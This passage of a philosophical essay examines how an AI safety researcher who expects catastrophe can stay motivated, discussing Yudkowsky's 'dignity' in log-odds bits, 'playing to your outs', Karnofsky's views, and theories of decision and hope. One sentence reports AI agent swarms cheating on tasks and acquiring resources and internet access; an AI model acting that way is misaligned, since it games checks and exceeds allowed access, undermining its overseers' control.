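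Suppose one project raises the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2%, and another raises it from 50% to 67%. Both roughly double the odds of survival, the first from 1:999 to about 1:499 and the second from 1:1 to about 2:1, so each gains one bit. But with eight billion people alive, the first project saves eight million lives in expectation and the second more than 1.3 billion.

The researcher's 3% means odds of 3 to 97. One bit would take her to 5.8%, a second to 11%, a third to 20%, a fourth to 33% and a fifth to just under 50%. The first bit adds less than three percentage points and the fifth nearly seventeen, but she needs all five to get from 3% to about even odds. Bits therefore appeal to someone whose chances are low, because a doubling that barely changes the percentage still counts as visible progress. Yudkowsky wrote that it is hard to feel motivated about doubling humanity's chances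 when that only takes them "from 0% to 0%".

Bits also help people with very different expectations talk to each other. Suppose one person puts the risk of doom at 99% and another at 20%, and researchers then solve a problem that both consider very important. The pessimist might come down to 98% and the optimist to 10%. Both have moved by roughly one bit in log odds, although the percentages make them seem to disagree about how much the discovery mattered. One reader of the post compared them to two plane crash survivors swimming to shore, who can agree on how far they have swum even if one thinks the shore is three miles away and the other thinks it is a thousand.

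### Whether log odds are the goal

Someone who took log odds as the goal itself would make strange choices. For example, one policy might leave humanity with either a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival, with equal probability, while another would leave it with 0.5% for certain. The first is better for anyone who wants people to survive, because it gives a 0.55% chance overall. But the second has the higher average log odds, because falling from 0.5% to 0.1% lowers log odds more than rising from 0.5% to 1% increases them. For the same reason, a person who maximised average log odds at such low probabilities could have a motive not to find out how bad things are.

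When a commenter raised this problem, Yudkowsky replied that one plays for the probability of survival in the long run and chases bits in the short run, while still at the bottom of the curve. He compared this to a gambler who stakes only a fraction of her money on each bet because she expects to bet again. His own conduct fits that answer. He says in the post that he fought hardest when survival seemed about 50% likely and the curve was steep, which he would have had no reason to do if he valued every bit equally. He also introduced the unit to reframe the problem "especially on an emotional level". So the goal is still survival, and log odds serve mainly as motivation, with some use as a guide to the next step.

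The device can mislead the researcher when she is unsure where on the curve she stands. Suppose her 3% is an average of two cases. She is 95% sure that the situation is grim and survival has a 0.5% chance, but she thinks there is a 5% chance that she has misjudged it and survival has a 50% chance. One project would add a bit only in the grim case, raising the chance of survival there from 0.5% to just under 1%. Another would add a bit only in the hopeful case, raising the chance there from 50% to 67%. Weighted by her credences, the first project adds 0.47 percentage points to the chance of survival and the second adds 0.83, so the second is better. If she compared expected bits, she would choose the first, because she thinks the grim case is nineteen times as likely.

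So the questioner with the clever scheme is partly right. It can be sensible to work on an unlikely but hopeful case, because effort may achieve more there. But the researcher reaches this conclusion by giving the hopeful case a weight of 5%, rather than assuming it is true. She would still reject the second project if it did enough damage in the grim case.

The evidence on whether the device motivates people is anecdotal. *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* (2022), which appeared within two weeks of the post, reports that people were deciding to enter the field and that far more posts about AI were appearing on LessWrong, the forum where Yudkowsky had published. AI labs released impressive results in the same fortnight, so Yudkowsky's post may not have been the cause. One reader wrote that the post had helped persuade them to work on alignment. Another said that they would not fight nearly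 as hard for dignity as for a wonderful future. Ladish had recently talked to a leading alignment researcher who had lost some motivation because of Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail.

Dignity may also be easier to judge than survival. A commenter on Ladish's post argued that when every plan seems to leave the chance of survival at about zero, people can still tell which plan is saner and shows more concern about the outcome. The commenter compared this to tidying up a computer program without knowing where the bugs are. But people may start to trust a score just because they have one. *Playing in the dark*, an essay on how little feedback AI safety work provides, describes American officials who followed the Vietnam War through casualty statistics and kill ratios, which improved while the United States was losing. A researcher who awards herself a bit for every sensible-looking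 project could make the same mistake, since nobody can check whether any project has doubled the odds of survival.

### Playing to one's outs

Ladish accepts Yudkowsky's strategy but finds the phrase "dying with dignity" depressing, and proposes "play to your outs", from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, instead. A player's outs are the cards that could still win her a losing game. Suppose she will lose next turn unless she draws one of two particular cards from the forty left in her deck. She should save whatever she needs to play those cards, even if spending it now would make her defeat less lopsided, because drawing one of them is her only chance of winning. She does this knowing that the chance is only 5%.

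This player is planning around something unlikely, as the questioner wanted to, and she is right to do it. But she knows every card that could save her, and a narrow defeat is worth no more to her than a heavy one. People trying to prevent an AI catastrophe have neither advantage. Joe Collman, commenting on the post, stressed that people do not know all their outs and never will. Someone who plays to the outs she can think of may be ruining others she hasn't noticed. Another commenter added that one of the outs might be that the next few turns go less badly than expected, in which case sound general play beats almost any special plan. Outside the game, the harm a plan does also matters. A drastic measure might be justified if it improved the chance of survival by 2% but not if it improved it by 0.02%, whereas a player who cares only about winning would take it in both cases.

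Ladish anticipated part of this. Since nobody has a list of outs, playing to them may mean spending most of one's time looking for some, for example by seeking new alignment strategies or talented people to work on them. Ladish knew of no outs in 2022 and was working on things that an out might require. The post also distinguishes comfortable improbabilities from things that *have* to go right in any plan that avoids extinction, and says it is legitimate to pick one of these necessary things and work on it. This is the case where the questioner's reasoning is correct. If every route to survival needed both a treaty and a working test for hidden reasoning, the researcher could build her test as if there would be a treaty, because without a treaty the test would save nobody.

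Collman still worried about the few readers who might take the phrase as permission for something dangerous. Devising a plan that does enormous damage is much easier than devising one that solves the problem, so a slogan has to inspire many good plans for each bad one. Ladish replied that people drawn to rash and destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, citing the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. That is limited comfort, since the cult still killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground.

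Raymond Arnold, another commenter, doubted that the approach would work for a whole field. He expected a hundred people without shared leadership to get in each other's way if they all played to their own outs. The essay on feedback, which also appeared under the title *Our work is low skill expression*, gives a reason to want some variety in people's plans. A strong professional poker player has an edge of about 5% of the money wagered over a competent one, and luck hides the difference for roughly the first hundred thousand hands. People in AI safety will never get that many tries, so they can't tell from results whose judgement is best. The essay therefore recommends a diversified portfolio of bets, including some that look inferior. A hundred people with different outs would be such a portfolio, as long as none of their plans wrecked the others.

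The two slogans may suit different moments. One commenter needed to go through something like mourning before accepting how bad the odds were, but did not want to work in that mood all day and expected "play to your outs" to be better for daily work. Others preferred Yudkowsky's version because they thought it was harder to misuse. Ladish would probably not object to either view, since he claimed to be only somewhat confident that the new phrase helped "people like me".

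### Surviving with little dignity

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, disagrees with Yudkowsky more about the facts than about the right attitude to them. In *Success without dignity* he gives humanity a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the AI safety field stops growing and produces no surprising insights, a future that would be very undignified by Yudkowsky's standards.

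Karnofsky argues that several things could go right by luck. AI systems of roughly human ability might turn out to be easy to align, perhaps because they learn from human writing what people mean by their instructions. Companies might test their systems hard for ordinary commercial reasons, such as fear of lawsuits, and might train some AI systems to report on the dangers of others. If safe systems came to outnumber dangerous ones, people could use them to do alignment research or to persuade governments to act. Karnofsky grants that each step could fail, but he thinks most successful human ventures, including the eradication of smallpox, look like a mess from close up. He also thinks a flawed effort can still work, just as a bednet with gaping holes can still keep someone from getting malaria.

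This affects what people should work on. Someone who thinks that only a miracle can save humanity will concentrate on gaining time and finding brilliant people with unexpected ideas. Karnofsky thinks that good communication, computer security, technical standards and a decent reputation with regulators could improve the odds too. He suspects that some people favour the first view because they prefer deep intellectual work to public relations. That may be true of some of them, but their motives are not evidence about the odds.

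A commenter on *Success without dignity* found it far-fetched that things might go right just by luck. The commenter argued that people who introduce powerful technologies have rarely shown much foresight about the results, and gave social media and processed food as examples. These examples support moderate pessimism, but the harm was far short of extinction, so they fit Karnofsky's picture of a badly managed world that survives.

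Events since 2023 are a bigger problem for Karnofsky. He hoped that systems of human-level ability would find it too hard to coordinate against people. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes swarms of AI agents that worked together over the summer of 2026 to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. That makes one of his lucky breaks less likely, but it doesn't refute him, because he named several and claimed only a chance above 10%. The researcher could accept his argument about luck, give each break a lower chance, and arrive at 3%.

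### What Yudkowsky and Soares argue now

Yudkowsky kept speaking in much the same terms for a while after 2022. In 2023 he published an article in *Time* calling for a moratorium on large AI training runs, though he had thought governments were very unlikely to adopt one. When asked why he had bothered, he said that not even trying to say what ought to be done seemed to "lack dignity". In another interview that year, *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, the hosts asked him about a line they attributed to MIRI's leadership: "We've given up hope, but not the fight."

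By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares were demanding that governments act and making a conditional claim, which is the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *The Problem* (Bensinger and colleagues, 2025), which both men co-authored, MIRI says that human extinction is the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like current methods, but that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe. *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (Soares, 2026) repeats the conditional claim, calling extinction the "most likely outcome" if anyone builds such a system. A person can accept this claim and make this demand without assuming that governments will act.

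Yudkowsky's emphasis has changed since 2022, when he wrote that getting people to listen would not be enough. He thought that even if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook would destroy the world about a year later. An international treaty is meant to solve this problem by stopping Facebook as well. Yudkowsky also seems less interested in partial success now. According to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*, he told the *New York Times* that he would call the book a success if it contributed to an effective treaty, and that anything else would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death". The Decoder concludes that he considers all other safety work meaningless. The quotation is only about what would make the book a success, but if he were still counting bits of dignity, he would probably have placed more value on a near miss.

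Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares gives better than even odds that humanity has less than a decade left. He has stopped saving for retirement, so he is not living as if the campaign to prevent catastrophe will succeed. But he also says "I don't think it's inevitable" and that he does everything he can to stop it. He adapts C. S. Lewis's 1948 remark that if the atomic bomb came, people should be playing tennis, not cowering. Soares would like people to be lobbying their governments for treaties if AI catastrophe comes. This resembles the older idea of dignity, though he does not measure it in bits.

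Yudkowsky still uses the word "dignity", mostly about his own behaviour. In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (December 2025), he explained that going mad because the world is ending would be a boring cliché and beneath his dignity. He was as firm as in 2022 that people should not adopt beliefs for their usefulness. To get out of bed, he sometimes pictures himself getting up and lets the picture turn into movement. He says the picture feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan and does not raise his estimate of how likely he is to get up.

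Yudkowsky's campaign for a treaty stakes a great deal on something unlikely. Whether that makes it the kind of scheme he warned against depends on Karnofsky's question about luck. If Yudkowsky is right that nobody survives without a halt, every surviving world includes a halt, and he loses nothing by planning around one. If Karnofsky is right that people survive in some worlds without a treaty, a campaigner who ignored those worlds could damage work that would have saved people there.

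## Whether serious effort requires believing one will succeed

A campaigner can plan around a treaty she does not expect to get, but people may doubt that she is serious about winning it. If she says she has decided to win a treaty and will probably fail, they can fairly ask what she has decided. Marušić (2012), in *Belief and Difficult Action*, holds that a decision is serious only if the person making it believes she will carry it out. If he is right about all serious effort, then the first of the three claims that seemed to trap the researcher is true, and the researcher cannot be working seriously.

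### The puzzle of difficult action

Marušić's main example is a smoker who decides to quit. She throws away her cigarettes, tells her family she won't smoke again, and moves her dinner reservation to the non-smoking section. But she has read in a medical journal that most ex-smokers try several times, often eight to ten, before they quit for good, and she has no reason to think she is different. If she believes she has smoked her last cigarette, her belief goes against the evidence. But if she doesn't believe it, she can't sincerely tell her family she won't smoke, and it is hard to see why she moved the reservation.

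Three plausible claims conflict: people should not believe something when they have evidence that it may well be false; a serious decision requires believing that one will carry it out; and people seriously decide to do things that, on the evidence, they may well not do. Marušić thinks that even a train with a 66% chance of being on time "may well" be late, so someone who believes outright that it will be on time goes against her evidence. A person can therefore face the puzzle even when she will probably do what she decides to do.

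Marušić gives two arguments for the claim about seriousness. First, somebody who has seriously decided to quit smoking plans on it, says she will do it and acts as if she will, and these are the usual signs of belief. Second, a decision should settle what one is going to do, and a smoker who thinks she will probably smoke again has not settled it.

Marušić argues that appealing to acceptance does not solve the puzzle. On Cohen's broad notion of acceptance, the smoker still has to choose between accepting that she will quit and accepting that she will probably fail, so the puzzle returns. On Bratman's notion, what she accepts can vary with the setting, but a decision has to hold in every setting. If she takes her success for granted at the restaurant but not at a party, she has not decided to quit.

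Marušić also points out that people can accept things they could not possibly decide. If you invite a friend to dinner and she probably can't come, you might still set a place for her and cook enough food. You then accept, for planning purposes, that she will be there, but you cannot *decide* that she will, because that depends on her. This seems right, and it shows that accepting something is not enough for deciding it, though it does not show that belief is what is missing.

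### Marušić's solution

Marušić keeps the claim about seriousness and gives up the rule that belief must always follow the evidence. His argument has six steps:

1. A person can settle whether she will do something either by predicting it from evidence or by deciding it, on the basis of her reasons for doing it.
2. When doing it is up to her, she should decide it and not predict it.
3. Something can be up to her even though she has evidence that she may well fail.
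4. So it can be rational for her to decide, seriously, to do something difficult.
5. Deciding seriously involves believing that she will do it.
6. So she should believe that she will do it, even against the evidence.

The first step comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. Suppose a woman goes to the park every Wednesday and is deciding whether to go today. It would be absurd for her to reason that she will very probably go because today is Wednesday. She asks herself whether she wants to go and whether she has promised to be somewhere else. A detective following her would use her record to predict whether she will go.

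The third step depends on what "up to her" means. Marušić holds that something is up to us if and only if, in every possible world (every way things could go) where we fail to do it, we fail because we stop trying. Quitting smoking fits this definition because the only way to fail is to light a cigarette. But an applicant to Yale Law School can do everything right and still lose to better candidates, so getting in is not up to the applicant.

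Marušić and Schwenkler put both kinds of uncertainty into one example in *Agency and Evidence*. You want to run a marathon that assigns places by lottery. You have an 80% chance of getting a place and, if you get one, an 80% chance of running. The odds are the same, but you can only wait and see whether you get a place, whereas you can decide to run. It would be strange to make that decision conditional on whether you turn out to run.

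Marušić thinks people should still take evidence of difficulty into account. The smoker should consider it when she decides whether quitting is worth the effort and how to go about it, but she shouldn't use it to predict her own failure. He admits that she could easily infer from the statistics that she will probably smoke again, but says she should refrain from doing so, even though she would learn something true about herself. He applies this even to Saint Peter. Christ told Peter that he would deny him three times, and Marušić thinks Peter was right to go on intending not to and right not to believe the prediction. He suspects that some readers will take this as a refutation of his view, which would be understandable.

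### What is up to a researcher

Preventing an AI catastrophe is not up to the researcher in Marušić's sense. As with the lottery for places, her effort does not settle the outcome, which also depends on companies, governments and the behaviour of systems that nobody has built yet. The success of her project is not up to her either, since her test may fail because AI models can hide their reasoning in ways that she cannot detect, however long she tries. Marušić's argument therefore does not justify her believing the outcome claim or the project claim. He similarly says that practical reasons cannot justify believing in God, because it is not up to us whether God exists.

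The researcher might try to get round this by setting aside the worlds in which companies and governments don't cooperate. Marušić does let people set some possible worlds aside. When two people marry, for example, each may decide to stay for life, although either could fail because the other leaves. But the couple are setting aside an exception, and the researcher thinks companies and governments won't cooperate in most worlds, so she would be setting aside what she expects to happen. She would be left with the belief that catastrophe will be avoided if everybody else does what is necessary, which even the gloomiest of her colleagues could share.

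Humanity as a whole may be able to avoid catastrophe just by not building certain systems. But nobody decides for humanity, so the researcher has to predict what other people will do. The head of an AI company, however, may be able to decide whether the company trains a dangerous model, so "we will probably train it anyway" would be a poor answer from that person.

The researcher can decide to keep working. Suppose that half the people in her position leave the field within five years. Marušić would say that she can still decide to stay, and that she should then believe she will, despite those odds. Her decision doesn't commit her to staying whatever happens. Marušić and Schwenkler say that an ankle injury gives a runner a reason not to race, but that merely wanting to sleep in on the day doesn't. Similarly, the researcher would have a reason to leave if she learned that a company was using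 her test to sell a more dangerous system, but not if she merely felt discouraged one Monday.

She may not even have to believe this against the evidence. In *The Promising Puzzle* (2021), Anna Brinkerhoff argues that a person's evidence often supports believing that she will follow through, even when many other people have failed. The researcher has already stayed for years while expecting the worst, and that record is better evidence about her than the average for her field.

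Marušić would object to describing her decision as a decision to *try*, because he thinks deciding merely to try doesn't solve the puzzle. If trying to quit smoking means holding out when one badly wants a cigarette, it is as hard as quitting. If it doesn't, the decision to try is empty. *Promising to Try* (2015) applies the same dilemma to promises. But the dilemma works only where success is up to the person, so that anyone who keeps trying will succeed. The researcher can keep trying to the end and still fail, so deciding to try is not a retreat from a bolder decision she could have made.

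Morton and Paul (2019) think that most people with long, difficult projects are in the researcher's position. *Grit* describes a student who turns down a well-paid job and moves across the country to start a PhD on a small stipend. She doesn't know whether she has the ability or will get the support she needs, so she can't tell whether continued effort will be enough. Morton and Paul think she can still fully commit herself with whatever confidence her evidence supports, as long as she believes success is possible. This is a much weaker requirement than Marušić's, and the researcher meets it at 3%. A strict fatalist could not seriously decide to change the outcome. Marušić would agree, since he said in the 3:AM interview *evidence agency and bad faith* that the impossible is not up to us.

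### The runner who hopes

Catherine Rioux, in *Hope*, challenges Marušić even where success is up to the person. She accepts that belief must follow the evidence but denies that a serious decision requires believing one will succeed. Her example is Betsy, who has failed several times to become athletic and now decides to run a marathon. Betsy thinks her chances are low, but she believes neither that she will run it nor that she won't. She tries different training plans, runs with a partner and hires an expensive coach. When people ask, she says, "I hope to run. This is why I do all these things."

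Betsy's decision seems real, because she would be irrational to enter a bicycle race on the same day or to forget to register for the marathon. Someone who had only decided to do a bit of running and see how it went could still consider the bicycle race. Marušić thinks someone like Betsy cannot act coherently, since she is in no position to plan either as if she will run or as if she won't. Rioux replies that she can make conditional plans, such as saving some money for next year's race in case she misses this one, as long as she can still afford the coach. The researcher also plans conditionally when she works on a test for hidden reasoning and helps to write a plan for shutting down data centres.

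Rioux also thinks that believing in success can do harm. Suppose you have decided to give up coffee, and the sensible precaution is a long detour around the café. If you are convinced that you will succeed, the detour looks like a waste of time. Rioux offers no data on whether believers take fewer precautions, and Marušić tells them to consider how difficult the task is when they choose their means. But it is hard to take a danger fully into account while refusing to infer that it will probably make you fail.

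On Rioux's account, hoping for success involves attending to it as a real possibility, which leads people to look for ways of achieving it. Betsy has a special reason to hope because she, unlike a spectator, has to find the means. Rioux can therefore explain Marušić's observation that someone who has made a decision should view her future differently from an onlooker, without asking Betsy to believe anything against the evidence.

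Betsy suspends judgement, while the researcher is 97% confident of catastrophe, and it would be natural to say that she simply believes it will happen. This difference matters because Rioux holds that it is irrational to hope for something one *knows* won't happen, and that deciding to do something plausibly requires not believing that one won't do it.

The researcher is within the first limit. Someone who holds three of the hundred tickets in a raffle is 97% likely to lose, but she doesn't know she will lose until the draw, and it wouldn't be odd for her to hope to win. The researcher's evidence is worse, because her 3% chance of success is a rough estimate that well-informed people disagree with.

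Under the second limit, she can't coherently intend to prevent the catastrophe if she believes that it will happen anyway. But she can intend to build the test, run it on the companies' models and publish what she finds, while *hoping* that catastrophe will be avoided. Similarly, a doctor whose patient will probably die intends to give the treatment and hopes that the patient will live. Rioux's answer therefore still works for the researcher, provided that she intends the work and hopes for the outcome. Betsy did not need to separate the two, because she both intended and hoped to run the marathon.

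### How much bad news a committed person may discount

Long projects produce discouraging evidence, and researchers have to decide how to respond to it. Morton and Paul think that people often abandon difficult goals because they lose confidence rather than because they give in to temptation. A PhD student who quit as soon as a few rejections made law school look like the better option would never finish anything hard, but if she ignored the rejections, she could not improve her work or tell when to stop.

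Morton and Paul's solution relies on an evidential threshold, their term for how strong new evidence must be before a person changes her mind. People already vary their thresholds. Someone who urgently needs to pay in a cheque wants better evidence that the bank is open than someone who is just passing. Morton and Paul argue that more than one threshold can be reasonable in the same situation, and that a person may choose among these on practical grounds. A higher threshold protects committed people from giving up too early, so they may require stronger evidence than an impartial observer would before concluding that they will fail. They still base their beliefs on evidence, and the usefulness of persevering affects only how quickly they revise those beliefs.

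Some philosophers reject this because they think any body of evidence supports exactly one attitude. Even if Morton and Paul are right, people have only limited latitude in what to believe. Morton and Paul say that some people persevere only through delusion and ought to quit. They develop the view mainly for outright beliefs, but they intend its outline to apply to credences too. Suppose the researcher gave her test a 20% chance of working and its first trial fails. If reasonable people would now put the chance between 12% and 18%, she may settle on 18% until she has seen another trial. If four more trials fail and the reasonable range drops to between 2% and 4%, she may say 4%, but not 18%.

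This helps her little with the outcome claim. A higher threshold preserves existing confidence, and at 3% she has hardly any. It could even keep her at 3% when good news arrives. Commitment may justify waiting for stronger proof before she concludes that her test will not work, but not before she concludes that it does harm.

Morton and Paul add that the right threshold depends on a person's circumstances. People in poverty may do better to respond quickly to bad news, because they can't afford to put years into something that fails. The researcher may have plenty of money, but she is short of time if she thinks catastrophe could be only a few years away. That is a reason for her to give up failing projects sooner than an academic with a long career ahead would, but not to give up the work altogether.

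Rioux (2021), in *Hope as a Source of Grit*, describes another way to persevere, which doesn't depend on reading the evidence differently. In the paper's example, six publishers have rejected the first novels of two friends, Gabriel and Jules. They want success equally and agree about the odds, but Jules gives up while Gabriel, who still hopes, keeps submitting. Rioux thinks both can be rational, because Gabriel's hope makes him give more weight to how well things might go than to the chance that they go fairly well.

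Rioux relies here on the philosopher Lara Buchak's decision theory. Suppose each friend has a 10% chance of publishing a novel. Publication is worth 100 to each of them, failure is worth nothing, and an ordinary job is worth 15 for certain. On the standard theory, writing is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, so both should take the job. Buchak allows people to replace the probability *p* with a weight *r*(*p*) that reflects their attitude to risk. If Gabriel's weight is the square root of *p*, writing is worth about 0.32 × 100 = 32 to him, and he should continue.

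With the same weighting, the researcher would treat a 3% chance of survival as the standard theory treats a 17% chance. She would not have to believe anything false, and she would see far more point in her work compared with a safe and pleasant career. The weighting would not favour the desperate scheme that lowers the overall chance of survival from 3% to 2.6%, because 2.6% gets less weight than 3%. But it would also make her more inclined to try to save everyone with a small chance of success, and less inclined to help fewer people for certain. Gabriel mainly risks his own career, and it is less clear that she may take the same attitude to risk when other people would bear the loss.

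### James's leap

In all these cases the odds stay the same whatever the person believes. Jackson, for example, set aside the possibility that confidence would lengthen the hiker's jump across the crevice. William James, an American philosopher and psychologist, was interested in cases where belief does change the odds. In *The Sentiment of Rationality*, he imagined a climber in the Alps who can escape only by a terrible leap. Confidence steadies the climber's feet, while self-doubt makes him hesitate until he is exhausted and falls. Marušić quotes James's line that, for truths that depend on our own actions, "faith based on desire is certainly a lawful and possibly an indispensable thing".

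Suppose that a climber has a 20% chance of making a leap if she doubts herself and a 30% chance if she is sure of success. Out of a hundred such climbers, ten more will live if all of them are confident than if all of them doubt themselves. That is an excellent reason to become confident, but seventy of the confident climbers will still fall, despite believing that they would make it. Once the climber is confident, she can count the effect of her confidence as evidence, but she should still conclude that she will probably fall. Her belief that she will succeed could be justified this way only if holding it raised her chance to something like 95%. Even then, she could not have reached the belief by reasoning from the evidence, because that evidence would not exist until she held the belief. Marušić makes this objection to the philosopher David Velleman, who treats intentions as beliefs that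 make themselves true.

Marušić's argument doesn't help the climber, since she can try as hard as she can and still fall. But she may not need to believe that she will succeed. Taking a few practice run-ups or keeping her eyes on the far edge might steady her just as well, and she can do both while thinking that she has a 30% chance. If only a firm belief would steady her, the useful belief would conflict with her evidence, and most people would forgive her for adopting it.

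Confidence can also hurt her chances. Suppose the gap is narrower ten minutes' walk away, and anybody would have a 45% chance of clearing it there. A climber who is certain of making the first leap has no reason to go and look. Her confidence added ten percentage points to her chance at the wide gap, but it kept her from gaining fifteen by walking.

For the researcher, the benefit is small even if confidence works. Suppose that believing in her test would raise its chance of success from 20% to 30%. On her earlier figures, 5% if the test works and 2.5% if it doesn't, her credence in the outcome claim would rise from 3% to

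0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 2.5% = 3.25%.

A gain of a quarter of a percentage point is worth having when eight billion lives are at stake. But even if confidence guaranteed that the test would work, she would still put the chance of avoiding catastrophe at only 5%, so no amount of faith in her project could make it reasonable for her to believe that catastrophe will be avoided.

### What confidence does for performance

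Psychologists have tested whether optimism helps people perform, and the benefit seems smaller than most people think. In *(Too) Optimistic about Optimism* (2015), Elizabeth Tenney, Jennifer Logg and Don Moore ran experiments comparing how much people expect optimism to help with how much it does. In one task, people searched crowded pictures for the cartoon character Waldo. Optimism made the searchers persist longer, but it did not improve their performance as much as people had predicted.

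An experiment that Morton and Paul describe also suggests that confidence helps mainly by keeping people from giving up. Men usually do better than women on tests of mentally rotating shapes, but when Zachary Estes and Sydney Felker required everyone to answer every question, the difference effectively disappeared. The less confident participants had apparently been losing marks by skipping questions they could have answered. Confidence would do little for someone who would answer every question anyway, and the researcher, who has worked for years while expecting catastrophe, may be that kind of person.

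Picturing success can even reduce effort. Heather Kappes and Gabriele Oettingen reported four experiments in *Positive Fantasies about Idealized Futures Sap Energy* (2011). People who imagined an ideal future had less energy afterwards, measured partly by blood pressure, than people who imagined the future in a more questioning, negative or neutral way. In one experiment, students who fantasised about a wonderful week ahead felt less energetic and got less done during that week. A fantasy differs from a belief, since people can daydream about things they don't expect. It also differs from what Rioux recommends to Betsy, who thinks about success in order to work out how to reach it. But a researcher who kept up her spirits by picturing a world saved from AI might work less as a result.

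These tasks were short, and none resembles a career in AI safety. Results in this area of psychology also do not always hold up. Morton and Paul cite a replication attempt by many laboratories that cast doubt on the finding that willpower runs down with use. If persistence is the main benefit of optimism, its value depends on whether persisting is a good idea. Waldo is in the picture, so an optimist who keeps looking can find him. The researcher does not know whether a working test exists, and extra persistence might keep her on that project for two more years when she could have moved to a better one.

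## What hope is, and how it differs from optimism

The researcher can intend to do her work and merely hope that people survive, but philosophers disagree about what hope requires. On some accounts, she could want people to survive, believe they might, work towards it every day and still not hope for it.

### Desire and possibility

On the standard account, a person hopes for something if she wants it and believes that it is possible but not certain. Thomas Hobbes gave an early version in 1651, defining hope as "appetite with an opinion of attaining". In *Finding Hope*, Michael Milona explains why hope seems to need both parts. Like desire, hope moves people to act and draws their attention to what they want and how to get it, and nobody hopes for something she doesn't want. The belief separates hoping from wishing. Milona can wish to ride a magical dragon across the Milky Way, but he can't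 hope to, because it is impossible. People also don't hope that the sun will rise tomorrow, because they are certain that it will.

Andrew Chignell (2022), in *The Focus Theory of Hope*, questions both limits. He would answer "Obviously, yes" if asked whether he hoped that Pythagoras's theorem would still be true today, though it would be strange to volunteer it. He also thinks that a hoper needn't believe the outcome is possible, as long as she isn't certain that it is impossible. On this view, someone who has no idea whether anybody can align a superintelligent system can hope that somebody can, without first deciding that it is possible.

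The standard account sets no minimum probability for hope, so a credence of 3% is enough. It is not enough for optimism, which requires confidence. *A Perceptual Theory of Hope* (Milona and Stockdale 2018) points out that someone can sensibly say she is pretty pessimistic about something but still has some hope. The researcher is in that position, because she expects catastrophe but hopes for survival. If new evidence raised her credence in survival to 80%, she would become an optimist, but she would still be hoping for the same thing.

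Hope for the outcome does not require the difference claim either. People can hope that a friend's train arrived on time, though nothing they do now could change that. The fatalist colleague can hope that superintelligent systems turn out harmless just as sincerely as the researcher hopes for survival. So the researcher's hope does not by itself give her a reason to go to work.

### Two patients with the same odds

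Many philosophers think the standard account leaves something out. In *How We Hope*, Adrienne Martin (2013) argues this using two patients based on people she met in clinical trials. Alan and Bess both have terminal cancer and no standard treatments left. They join an early trial of an experimental drug, knowing it has less than a 1% chance of curing them. They want a cure equally badly. Alan says he hopes for one, but he stresses how poor the odds are and says he joined mainly to help future patients. Bess admits the drug will almost certainly fail, but says the bare possibility of a cure keeps her going and is her main reason for taking part.

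In Martin's version, then, Alan does hope, though less than Bess. Jack Kwong (2020), in *Hope and Hopefulness*, retells the story with an Alan who despairs. For Martin's version, defenders of the standard account have to explain how hopes can differ in strength when the desire and the odds are the same. For Kwong's, they have to explain why Alan doesn't hope at all. Philosophers often illustrate this second problem with Andy and Red, the prisoners in the film *The Shawshank Redemption*. Both want to escape and think it barely possible, but Andy hopes, while Red thinks hope is dangerous and despairs.

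The same contrast could arise between two AI safety researchers who both put the chance of avoiding catastrophe at 3%. One might say that this chance motivates her to keep working, while the other might say that he finds the work interesting and supposes it could help somebody.

### What Bess might have that Alan lacks

In *The Nature of Hope* (2009), Ariel Meirav argues that the difference lies in how people regard whatever will decide the outcome. Someone who hopes thinks the outcome depends on something outside her control, such as God, fate or other people, and sees it as on her side. Milona illustrates the view with two sailors. One hopes to survive her voyage because she believes the gods favour it. The other thinks the gods and the weather are against him, so he doesn't hope, even if he gives himself better odds than she gives herself. Bess might likewise believe that God is looking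 after her, while Alan believes that nothing is looking after him.

For the researcher, the outside factors are AI companies, governments and the AI systems themselves. On Meirav's account, if she regards all of them as hostile or indifferent, she despairs, whatever her credence. This seems wrong because, as Milona points out, someone can hope that a thoroughly corrupt political system will somehow produce a good result, and can treat the system as an obstacle while working for that result. A campaigner for an AI treaty may see her own government this way. Trusting the outside factors also doesn't guarantee hope. Milona cites Martin's example of a job seeker who despairs even though she sees her family and several social programmes helping her.

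Martin thinks the difference between Alan and Bess lies in what each treats as justified. Bess regards a chance of under 1% as good enough for her to let her desire for a cure guide what she does and feels, for instance by imagining a cure, planning for it and looking forward to it. She also regards that desire, and what would be good about a cure, as sufficient reason to do these things, and is ready to say so if challenged. Alan doesn't treat the odds as permitting this. Bess can hope in this way without exaggerating her chances. Martin rejects Pettit's suggestion that people with serious hopes act as if success were likely, because patients like Bess tend to hope for the best and plan for the worst.

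The researcher's chance is more than three times Bess's, but on Martin's account the size of the chance doesn't determine whether the researcher hopes. To hope, she has to treat 3% as good enough. She clearly treats it as good enough to work on, but she might think it foolish to look forward to anything beyond the next decade, or to let the thought of survival cheer her up. In that case she would hope less fully than Bess, even if she worked harder.

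Milona and Stockdale object that people can hope for things against their own judgement. In an example they take from the philosopher Luc Bovens, a man at a car race finds himself imagining a spectacular crash and wanting to sit near the bend where one is most likely. He hopes for a crash and is deeply ashamed of it. Someone else may badly hope to get back together with an abusive former partner while judging that it would be terrible to do so. Neither would defend the hope as Bess would defend hers. Similarly, a researcher might think that hope makes people in her field complacent, try to get rid of her own, and then feel a rush of it when two governments announce talks.

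Martin could reply that these are hopes, but not in the fullest sense. Yet a passenger who knows flying is safe can still be terrified during take-off, and nobody would say she isn't fully afraid. Milona and Stockdale therefore think that a hoper *feels* that she has reasons to act, whether or not she judges that she has them, much as a stick in water looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. Their objection seems right about what hope is, but Martin's conditions still describe whether the researcher would stand by her hope if a colleague called it foolish, which she would want to know about herself.

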